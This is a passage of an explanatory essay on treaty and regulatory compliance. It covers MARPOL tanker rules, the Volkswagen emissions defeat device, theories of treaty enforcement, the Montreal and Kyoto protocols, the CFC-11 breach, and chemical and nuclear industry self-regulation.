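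The average fine never exceeded $7,000 between 1975 and the early 1990s. Becker reasoned that an offender multiplies the punishment by the chance of receiving it. On that basis, even an owner whose ship had already been spotted faced an expected fine of at most about $2,300 if a port or coastal state handled the case, and about $1,000 if the flag state did. If patrols noticed one illegal discharge in ten, these amounts fell to $230 and $100. Courts were unwilling to offset the low chance of detection with very large fines because they wanted the punishment to fit the individual offence.

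A tanker without the required equipment risked losing its business altogether. It needed a survey to get insurance, and it needed insurance and a pollution certificate to trade internationally. Port authorities could also turn it away or detain it until it no longer threatened the sea, all without a trial. Detention cost an owner about $20,000 a day, by an estimate in Mitchell's later work. A week in port at that rate would cost $140,000, twenty times the largest average fine for a discharge.

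Few countries ever detained a tanker, and none did before MARPOL came into force in 1983. Even the United States, which had argued for strict rules for a decade, waited until then. Detaining a foreign ship under a purely American rule would have seriously infringed the flag state's rights, and the treaty removed that obstacle. Mitchell concludes that MARPOL worked by giving legal authority to those who already had a reason and the means to enforce the rule, without having to change the minds of governments that had opposed it.

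He also thinks the equipment rule worked mainly by preventing breaches. If owners had complied mainly because they feared punishment, some would probably have tested the rule to see which countries would enforce it. They didn't, presumably because they couldn't find a builder, a surveyor and an insurer who would all go along with an illegal ship.

### Whether the treaty made the difference

High compliance doesn't prove that a treaty changed anything, because owners might have bought the equipment anyway. This is partly true of crude oil washing, which saved an owner about $9,000 per voyage. Many companies adopted it in the mid-1970s, after oil prices had risen and before MARPOL required it. Owners of tankers built before 1980 could choose which equipment to install, and by 1991, 89% of these tankers had crude oil washing and only 36% had segregated ballast tanks.

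Load-on-top also spread mostly among owners who profited from it. Oil companies usually owned the oil in their ships, so they kept what they saved. Independent owners carried other people's oil and were paid for the amount they loaded, regardless of how much they delivered, so they didn't profit from saving it. This explains why the oil companies cut their discharges sharply during the 1970s while the independents hardly did.

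Segregated ballast tanks are the strongest evidence that the treaty worked, because they cost owners money and brought no financial return, yet nearly every owner who had to install them did. The threat of a unilateral American rule helped get the requirement adopted, but American pressure can't fully explain why owners complied. The United States built fewer than 5% of new tankers and took less than 20% of the world's oil imports, so owners could have installed the tanks on only enough ships to serve American ports. Japan, which opposed the tanks, had a larger share of tanker construction, registration and oil imports.

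According to Mitchell, the equipment rule also cut discharges at least as much as full compliance with the discharge limits would have, and most experts agreed that intentional discharges had declined since it took effect. He leaves open whether the benefit justified the cost. A discharge limit that everyone obeyed would have protected the sea for much less money, so part of the money spent on the tanks paid for the ability to check compliance.

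### Cars that recognised the test

Diesel cars also carry equipment to control pollution. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets pollution limits, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Regulators measured the exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, so manufacturers knew exactly what the test would involve.

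Volkswagen used this knowledge to cheat on emissions tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels detected when the car was being tested and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and breathing problems. American law prohibits such software, which it calls a "defeat device". When the EPA accused the company in September 2015, Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported that Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 of the cars in the United States since 2008.

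Neither a driver nor an inspector with a copy of the certificate could have noticed anything wrong. The evidence came from West Virginia University researchers working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They used portable instruments to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on ordinary roads in California. One Volkswagen released 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. The two cars used different systems to clean their exhaust, and DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports high emissions with both, so a fault in one type of equipment was an unlikely explanation.

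DW's *Volkswagen accused of evading clean air standards* put the possible fine at up to $18 billion, or about $37,000 per car. Suppose, for illustration, that the software was worth $1,000 per car to Volkswagen. A fine of $37,000 would then deter a company that cared only about expected profit if it thought the chance of being caught was above 2.7%. Volkswagen evidently thought the risk worth taking, and it went about seven years without being caught. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, besides the cost of buying back cars and compensating their owners. The penalties alone come to about $9,000 for each of the 482,000 cars. A fine of that size would deter the same company only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 11%.

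Other makers' cars also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, though a BMW in the American road tests mostly stayed within the limit. In 2016 the British government tested popular diesel cars from many makers and found no software like Volkswagen's outside the Volkswagen group, but the newer models' emissions on the road averaged about six times the laboratory limit. Many cars reduced their pollution controls in cold air, which their makers said was necessary to protect the engine. A standard that applies only to laboratory conditions can therefore lose much of its effect even if nobody hides anything from the inspector.

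The diesel cars had the required equipment and the right papers, but unlike a tanker's segregated ballast tanks, their equipment didn't always work fully. Once a tanker's pipes are separate, the crew can't mix ballast water with oil by turning something off. In a diesel car, software continually adjusts how hard the pollution controls work, and turning them down can save fuel or reduce wear. Crude oil washing lies in between, because a crew could leave the machines off but has a reason to use them. An inspector can rely on seeing the equipment if it can't be switched off, or if the owner has nothing to gain by switching it off. Otherwise someone has to measure the result under conditions that the manufacturer can't predict.

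### Help or punishment

The tanker treaty became part of a dispute about why states break agreements. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states are inclined to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this by counting, but they say the opposite view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is also an assumption. In their view, many breaches are not deliberate. A treaty may be unclear, a state may lack the money or skill to carry it out, or circumstances may change faster than its government can respond. They add that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of overall compliance, which depends on the interests it protects.

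If this is right, states should respond to most breaches with help. They can clarify the rule, provide money and expertise, and make everyone's conduct easier to see. Chayes and Chayes expect visibility to deter even a state considering a deliberate breach, since that state has less to gain if others will probably find out. They are sceptical of sanctions, which powerful states mostly impose on weak ones, and which can set off a long series of retaliations over a minor offence.

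Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly keep their treaties and rarely punish anyone, but they reject the conclusion that punishment is unnecessary. They give the analogy of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three quarters. She hears about as few mistakes at their concerts as at those in a rival district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the size of the change a treaty requires its depth, and they argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

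The two firms from the first section can illustrate their reasoning. Suppose that a firm which skips the test is punished for k years, during which both firms skip it, and that they then return to testing. Cheating doesn't pay if

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

The left side is what the firm gains in the year it cheats, and the right side is what it loses during the punishment. With the original profits, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1. If δ is 0.95, two years of punishment are enough to deter cheating. If the lone cheat could earn 9 million instead of 5, deterrence would take four years of punishment.

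In the model that Downs and colleagues use, two states with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. Deeper cuts benefit both states, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. Sustaining a 5% cut takes two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A study of actual treaties would find high compliance and little punishment simply because states had avoided the deeper cuts.

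Arms control offers some support for the argument. The first SALT agreement froze the number of American land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. The second would have allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Later treaties count against the argument because they made much deeper cuts without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties came as the Soviet system was changing or had already collapsed, so some of the cuts may have happened without them.

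They also argue that many breaches were plainly deliberate. Under the naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan and Italy built cruisers about 20% heavier than they had announced, which is hard to blame on unclear wording. Members of international fisheries commissions often let their crews exceed the agreed catch. The worst offenders included rich countries that could have afforded to monitor their boats but saw no point while others ignored the rules.

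Downs and colleagues think governments limit penalties on purpose. Political leaders sometimes gain more from breaking a trade agreement, for example to protect a domestic industry during a recession, than they would lose from any credible punishment. Since they all expect to be in that position some day, they set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow it occasionally. One possible remedy is to admit only states that will rarely need to break the rules, which allows a deeper agreement among fewer members.

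Both sides can cite the tankers as evidence. Downs and colleagues treat them as proof that visibility works only when backed by a threat, since ships without the right certificate faced detention. They overstate the contrast a little by describing discharges before 1978 as three to thirty times a legal limit that wasn't yet in force. But the failure of the discharge rule does support their view of why parties break agreements. Load-on-top was simple and needed no new equipment, so most owners who kept dumping oil could have stopped but had too little reason to. Compliance with the segregated ballast tank rule is also evidence that a demanding rule can hold when backed by a serious penalty.

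Chayes and Chayes can point out that port authorities hardly ever used that penalty. It could still have deterred owners, because a threat never has to be carried out if everyone believes it. But the owners' behaviour doesn't fit a simple theory of deterrence well either, since they complied from the start without testing the threat. The most useful part of the arrangement may have been that an owner couldn't break the rule without the cooperation of several other businesses. This is hard to describe as either help for the owner or punishment after the fact.

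Volkswagen is a company that broke a national law, so its case can't settle why states break treaties, but it does show the limits of both remedies. The company understood the rule, so help with reading it would not have stopped software designed to fool the test. Penalties in the billions didn't stop it either while regulators measured only what the company had prepared for them. The high emissions that the British tests found in other makers' cars fit the view of Chayes and Chayes better. The rule allowed those cars to be clean in the laboratory and dirty on the road, and regulators could improve matters by adding a road test.

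## The ozone treaty and the climate treaty

States choose whether to join a treaty, and most treaties let them withdraw after giving notice. An environmental treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in and complying than by leaving or cheating. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) was pessimistic about how much such treaties can achieve when many countries share the resource. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, achieved far more than his model suggests is normal. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, fits the model well.

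### Why only a few countries join

Suppose 20 equal countries can each remove one unit of pollution. Removing a unit costs a country 3.5 and benefits each of the 20 countries by 1. A country that acts alone loses 2.5, so without a treaty no country acts. If all 20 act, each gains 20 − 3.5 = 16.5.

The members of a treaty do what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. With k members, each unit they remove is worth k to the group and costs 3.5, so they act only if there are at least four of them. With exactly four, each member gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the other three stop removing units, because each unit would cost 3.5 and bring them only 3. The country that left then gets nothing, so all four stay in the treaty.

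An outsider to a four-country treaty gets 4 without paying anything. If it joined as the fifth member, it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so it stays out. A member of any treaty with five or more countries would likewise gain 2.5 by leaving. Economists call a treaty stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, a test they took from the theory of price-fixing cartels. Here, the only stable treaty that achieves anything has four members.

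If the members of a larger treaty threatened to dissolve it when anyone left, the threat wouldn't be believable. When one country leaves a treaty of 20, the other 19 still get 15.5 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, makes this objection to theories in which a single departure ends the whole agreement. Barrett's 1994 paper also gets equally pessimistic results from a model in which countries interact repeatedly and can punish each other, but only in ways that the punishers wouldn't prefer to call off.

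Changing the cost of a unit changes the size of the stable treaty.

| Cost of a unit | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain if all 20 act | Total gain from the stable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 330 | 66 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 210 | 105 |
| 18.5 | 19 | 30 | 28.5 |

Nearly every country joins when a unit costs 18.5, but even full cooperation would gain them little. At a cost of 3.5, full cooperation would gain them eleven times as much, but the treaty achieves only a fifth of that gain. A member stays only if its departure would make the others stop cooperating, and they would stop only if they were barely benefiting from cooperation.

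Other assumptions about costs give similar results. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, report that early models typically predicted two or three members, and that a common version allows no more than four, however many countries there are. In their own model, the stable treaty can be larger if countries lose something by leaving. In the 20-country example, all 20 would stay if being outside the treaty lowered a country's payoff by at least 2.5.

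### How the ozone treaty kept its members

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) widely in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, letting through ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, and every country eventually ratified it.

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty unusually favourable. Ozone loss harms every country and was expected to cause many deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the gases was fairly cheap. Large countries had the most reason to act on their own. In the 20-country example, a country with five times the population of the others would gain 5 from a unit that costs it 3.5. The companies that made CFCs were also in the best position to make the substitutes, and the treaty created a market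 for these while closing the market for CFCs.

Poorer countries had less reason to bear the cost of complying. The treaty gave them easier limits at first, though they had to reach the same final level as everyone else. From 1990 it also compensated them for the cost, so a country whose costs were covered would save nothing by staying out. The money came from a Multilateral Fund, to which rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

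The treaty also banned trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. It limited each country's consumption (production plus imports minus exports) as well as its production, so a member couldn't close its factories and import CFCs instead. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that as more countries joined, the market open to non-members shrank until they had little choice but to join too.

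Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, calculate when this happens. Their members put tariffs on non-members, who retaliate. Let N be the number of countries, f the gain from free riding, and g the gain from free trade with one partner instead of a tariff war. A country does better by joining once the number of others that have joined is more than

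(N − 1)/2 + f/(2g).

In the 20-country example, f is 2.5. If g is 0.5, the tipping point is 12.

| Other countries in the treaty | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 12 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 15 | 20 | 17 |
| 19 | 26 | 19 |

The trade link turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if trade is valuable enough. When g is below about 0.13, a country does better by free riding even if every other country has joined.

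When non-members can retaliate, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. A country that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will therefore stay out. Negotiators can solve this by making the treaty take effect only when enough countries have ratified it, so that an early signatory risks nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg think the Montreal Protocol's minimum number of members served this purpose.

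They tested the idea on 400 students in groups of five. Under one rule, a single player could impose the trade link on the whole group. Under the other, the link took effect only if the number of players voting for it passed the tipping point, and those players then had to cooperate. When trade was worth little, all 20 groups tried the link under the first rule, but fewer than half succeeded. Only three quarters of the groups tried it under the second rule, but those groups succeeded. When trade was worth more, 19 groups tried the link under each rule. Fifteen succeeded under the first rule, and almost all did under the second.

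Non-members also had to believe that the members would carry out the trade ban. A country that stops trading usually hurts its own businesses too, and Barrett points out that threats tend to become less believable as they become more severe. But the members of the Montreal Protocol had a selfish reason to carry out this threat. Without the ban, factories in non-member countries could have taken over the business that the members' factories were giving up, and the ozone layer would have benefited little.

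The members never had to impose the trade ban, so it is hard to know how much difference it made. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Wagner which found that, because of the trade restriction, ratification by some countries led others to ratify, as we would expect if there were a tipping point. But many countries might have joined anyway, because the benefits were so large and their costs were covered.

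The same threat would be harder to make over climate change. Almost every product involves some emissions, so a ban could not be confined to a few chemicals. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on goods from non-members. In his analysis, non-members agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that such a promise isn't credible, because a country facing tariffs does better by imposing its own.

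### Kyoto's penalties

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average for 2008–12. The United States refused to ratify it. China, India and other developing countries joined, but the treaty set no limits on their emissions. Russia's limit was its 1990 level, and by 2005 its emissions were already 29% below that.

European governments tried to get other countries to act by making conditional commitments. In 1992 they proposed a carbon tax on condition that other rich countries adopted it too, and dropped it when those countries refused. Before Kyoto they offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did the same, but eventually agreed to 8%.

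An offer of this kind has to be large to change another country's decision. Suppose one of the 20 countries promises to act if the other 19 do. The last of those 19 to decide would still lose 1.5 by acting, because acting would cost it 3.5 and bring about two units worth 1 each to it, its own and the promised one. If three countries made the promise together, the last of the remaining 17 would gain 0.5, because its action would bring about four units.

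Kyoto had a penalty for missing a target, but countries had to impose it on themselves. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. As Barrett points out, the country also had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could hold out for one generous enough to cancel the penalty. It could also miss the next target and postpone the extra cuts again. The penalty wasn't legally binding either, because governments had never adopted the amendment required to make it so.

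The other members could suspend an offender's right to trade emission permits. But suspending a large seller would raise the price for countries that buy permits, and suspending a large buyer would lower it for countries that sell them. Either way, some countries that had kept the rules would be worse off and might object.

Trade rules are easier to enforce because a country can retaliate against the offender alone. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization ruled illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both parties hoped to win in the next presidential election. The United States removed its tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

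Canada's limit was 6% below its 1990 emissions, but by 2005 it was emitting 25% more than in 1990. The government that ratified the treaty hadn't adopted the policies needed to comply, and the next one gave up on the target. Canada later withdrew, as Grabisch and colleagues note, so it had no future limit from which to subtract a penalty.

Barrett and Dannenberg cite Barrett's 2003 result that getting countries to participate in a treaty is harder than getting participants to comply. Canada's exit illustrates the difficulty. A country can leave legally and gain whatever it could have gained by breaking its limit, so a penalty that applies only to members can't be harsher than the loss from being outside.

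Kyoto's members also weakened its terms to keep countries in. After the United States declined to ratify, Canada and Japan would ratify only if they received generous credit for the carbon their forests and land absorbed. Barrett argues that a treaty must secure membership, compliance and large cuts together, and that improving one usually makes the others harder to achieve. Tougher penalties, for example, give governments a reason to ask for weaker limits.

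CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Barrett cites a 2007 estimate that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to. But Montreal's better design wasn't the only reason it achieved more. Gradual climate change would benefit some countries and harm others, and cutting carbon dioxide costs more relative to its benefits than replacing CFCs did. Barrett therefore recommended separate treaties for different gases and industries, each with the penalty that suits it best. He thought several industrial gases in the Kyoto Protocol could have had a treaty like Montreal's.

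### The CFC-11 breach

By 2010 governments had reported an end to the production of CFCs for uses that release them into the air. Scientists check such reports by measuring the gases in the air. CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, breaks down slowly, at a rate they can estimate. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5,000 units of a gas and 2% of it breaks down each year, a loss of 100. If the total falls by only 40, someone must have released 60. Measurements downwind of a source can then help locate it.

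The measurements showed that CFC-11 emissions were rising when they should have been falling. According to *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, they grew by about 30%, or 15,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, between the early and middle 2010s. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* dates the unexpected emissions to 2012–2017 and attributes about 60% of the increase to eastern China. That would be about 9,000 tonnes a year, with the other 40% unexplained.

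Some CFC emissions are not breaches, because they come from old refrigerators and foam containing gas that was made legally. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* examines how much could be escaping from these sources, but *Unfinished business* concludes that only new production can explain the rise. Eastern China was also releasing more CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, two chemicals involved in making CFC-11, which suggests that factories there may have been producing CFC-11.

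The emissions then fell. South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*, a report on the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment, quotes the head of an environmental institute in Washington as saying that measurements had returned to where they should be, without anyone admitting guilt. The measurements took at most about five years to return to that level after the unexpected emissions ended in 2017, and probably less, though the report gives no annual figures.

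Evidence of the secret production emerged only from the middle of the decade, so the producers had several years of sales before anyone could respond. *Unfinished business* calls the detection quick, which is fair for a secret activity somewhere in the world. Official production figures didn't reveal the activity because the producers hadn't reported what they made. Air measurements detect a gas only once it escapes, and much of the CFC-11 in foam stays there for years, so some of the harm will come after production has ended. The atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka told the agency that if a substantial amount of the illegal gas is still in foam and equipment, it could delay the ozone layer's recovery by a few more years.

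The trade ban did not protect against this breach because it applied to countries that stayed out of the treaty. China was a member, and the offenders were presumably companies within it. Stopping them depended on the Chinese government's willingness to police its own industry once others had detected the emissions.

The ozone layer would have been a poor guide to whether countries were complying with the treaty. In 2026 the hole over the Antarctic was the largest in a decade, a year after one of the smallest since 1992. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that American government scientists attribute the increase to the weather and still expect the hole to close by the 2070s.

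A legal exemption may do more damage than the illegal production did. The treaty lets factories make ozone-destroying chemicals as raw material for other products, because its negotiators expected this use to decline and only 0.5% of the material to leak. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), an April 2026 study found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% of the material leaks. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

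The exemption also makes breaches harder to recognise. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 air samples from two sites to estimate that the region released 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, long after the ban on uses that release it. But factories are still allowed to use the chemical as a raw material, so the measurements alone can't show how much of the release was illegal. An inspector would have to compare them with complete production records, but *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* finds signs that companies aren't reporting everything they make.

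### Objections to Barrett's model

Barrett's simplest model treats all countries as identical. If countries differ, a large treaty can be possible when some pay others. Suppose two of the 20 countries gain 2 from each unit of pollution removed, and the other 18 gain nothing. Together the two gain 4 per unit, more than the cost of 3.5, so they can pay the other 18 to act. The 18 can't free ride because they don't benefit from the cleaner air, and neither of the two can leave without ending the scheme, so all 20 act. The Multilateral Fund used similar payments, although every country benefits from the ozone layer.

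Barrett later examined unequal countries himself, and *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) builds on that work to study agreements on clearing up space debris. But inequality alone isn't enough for a large treaty to cut emissions much. Grabisch and colleagues describe a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large treaties form only by including countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution. These countries contribute so little that total emissions hardly fall.

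The model also assumes that a country considering whether to leave expects the others to stay. If it instead anticipates that others may follow, more treaties can hold. A country that leaves the treaty of 20 gets a payoff of 19 at first, but other members may then leave too. If departures continue until 16 members remain, its payoff falls to 16, below the 16.5 it had as a member. By this reasoning, treaties of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 are all stable, assuming that no outsider joins to replace a member that has left. But Kyoto gives this idea little support. The American refusal to ratify didn't cause a general exit, and it isn't clear that the American government ever expected one.

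Members may also agree to cut less than would be best for them as a group. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, finds that a modest target can attract enough extra members to reduce total emissions by more than an ambitious one would. In his model, a treaty must be somewhat shallow to be large enough to matter, whereas critics of treaty compliance usually treat shallowness as a sign that the treaty has achieved little.

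In Barrett's model, countries have fixed preferences and care only about costs and benefits. *Earth stewardship* describes countries that want to do their part as long as most others do theirs. In the 20-country example, a country would have to value doing its part at 2.5 or more to resist free riding. Such a norm would create a stag hunt without tariffs. But it would still depend on most countries acting first, and a government that values its reputation at less than 2.5 would leave anyway. After a 1988 conference, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to cut their emissions by 20% by 2005, but none did.

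A treaty can also change costs. The Montreal Protocol began with small cuts in CFCs. Once companies had a market for substitutes, deeper cuts became cheaper, and governments adjusted or amended the treaty seven times by 1998 as they moved toward a complete phase-out. Barrett's one-off model leaves out this process. Grabisch and colleagues describe later models in which membership changes over time, and in some of them every country eventually joins. In another, governments can't make long-term commitments but can discuss what would happen if they reopened negotiations, and they can reach an effective agreement.

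Kyoto's supporters expected it to become stricter too, through a series of agreements after 2012. But its limits lasted only five years, so each country could negotiate the next ones from scratch. The Montreal Protocol's cuts were permanent, and a government that disliked a stricter version could have left the old one only by giving up trade with the other members.

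## Two industries that policed themselves: chemicals and nuclear power

Members of the Montreal Protocol could threaten outsiders with a trade ban. Competing companies that agree on a safety code can rarely make a similar threat, because antitrust law limits how far they may act together to punish one another. Two American industries wrote safety codes for themselves anyway, each after a disaster at one plant had turned the public against the whole industry. Chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care, and electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's reactors. The utilities seem to have had much more success.

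### Why one company's accident frightens the others

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The American public already distrusted chemical companies. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Few people distinguished between companies unless they lived near a plant.

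Investors didn't fully distinguish between chemical companies either. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and tracked share prices for five days after each one. The company responsible lost about 1% of its value on average. Other companies with chemical operations could lose value too, and they lost more after Bhopal than before it.

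In 1979, a nuclear reactor's core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the accident changed the utilities' view of one another. Officials recalled that before the accident each utility had behaved like an island. Afterwards, the first chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". A utility could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose them if an accident at a careless utility turned the public against nuclear power.

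This gives careful companies a reason to want a code, but careless ones may still have too little reason to follow it. As with the factories on the lake, each member's share of the harm shrinks as the group grows. If an accident cost an industry $10 billion in business and the loss were spread evenly, each of the 26 utilities that ran American reactors around 2010 would lose $385 million, while each of 1,500 chemical firms would lose less than $7 million. Real losses aren't spread evenly, though. A large company such as DuPont has more to protect, and King and Lenox found that larger and better-known firms were more likely to take part in Responsible Care.

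### A label without an inspector

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no standard for how clean a plant had to be. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could in principle do so by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

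A code like this can attract the wrong members, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the label is worth $2 million a year to a dirty company and $1 million to a clean one, because the dirty company has more to fear from lawsuits and regulators. Dues are $0.5 million. Following the code would cost the dirty company another $3 million but the clean company only $0.2 million, since the clean company already does most of what the code requires.

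If the association enforces the code, the clean company gains $0.3 million by joining and the dirty one would lose $1.5 million, so only the clean one joins. Without enforcement, the dirty company can join, ignore the code and gain $1.5 million. Ignoring the code after joining is called shirking, or moral hazard. The label loses value once outsiders notice that dirty companies carry it too. If its value halves, a clean company that follows the code loses $0.2 million a year by staying, while the dirty one still gains $0.5 million.

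King and Lenox looked for both problems in the reports that American factories must file on their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected of a plant its size in the same line of business.

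Members were dirtier than comparable non-members in 1990, but this is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it seems. The association had existed since 1872 and imposed the code on firms that already belonged to it, so most of them can't have joined for the label. King and Lenox also found no surge of dirty firms joining or clean firms leaving after 1990. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

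The case for shirking is somewhat stronger. By the study's firm-level estimate, non-members sped up their annual reductions by about 11 percentage points after 1989, and members by less than 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants. That second gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but this test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore advised caution about concluding that membership slowed improvement, but were more confident that it hadn't sped it up.

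The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have contributed by directing public attention to non-members. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the cut mostly to public pressure and more efficient production.

The programme did help protect the companies from the effects of one another's accidents. Barnett and King found that accidents did less harm to other chemical firms' share prices after Responsible Care began, and their results suggest that accidents at participating firms in particular became less damaging to the rest. Members had opened their plants to thousands of public tours, and the association had spent millions on advertising. Unlike fishermen who share a fishery, who have to leave enough fish in the sea, chemical companies could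 protect their shared reputation by reassuring people as well as by polluting less.

Accidents may be an exception to this discouraging record. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members may differ from other firms in ways that also affect accidents, so the researchers used differences in membership that resulted from regulatory pressure over pollution. That pressure should affect whether a firm joins but not how often its plants have accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

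The two estimates are far apart, but both favour the programme. The same economists found the opposite for pollution. Members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. The results may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

### What outside auditors changed

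The association reformed Responsible Care in response to its critics. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform. From 2005, every member had to hire independent auditors, complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

The new rule let economists compare members with non-members before and after certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made this comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on their frequency or severity. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), a similar study of emissions from 821 plants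 over the same years, found no discernible effect on average. Neither result rules out a small improvement, but if the audits had ended widespread shirking, the effect should have been clearer.

The audit criteria may explain this. According to an early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a company had to show that it had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but it didn't have to reach any particular level of emissions. An honest auditor could therefore certify a dirty plant with a well-organised management system. Government rules had also expanded. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities that Responsible Care required in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so certifying the code more strictly could then add little to what the law already demanded of everyone.

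### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) gives the fullest description of INPO's methods, with figures from about 2010. The Commission examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry after the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

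INPO inspects each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two more on site, and then take a week or two to write and review their report. They watch how the staff work, including how operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

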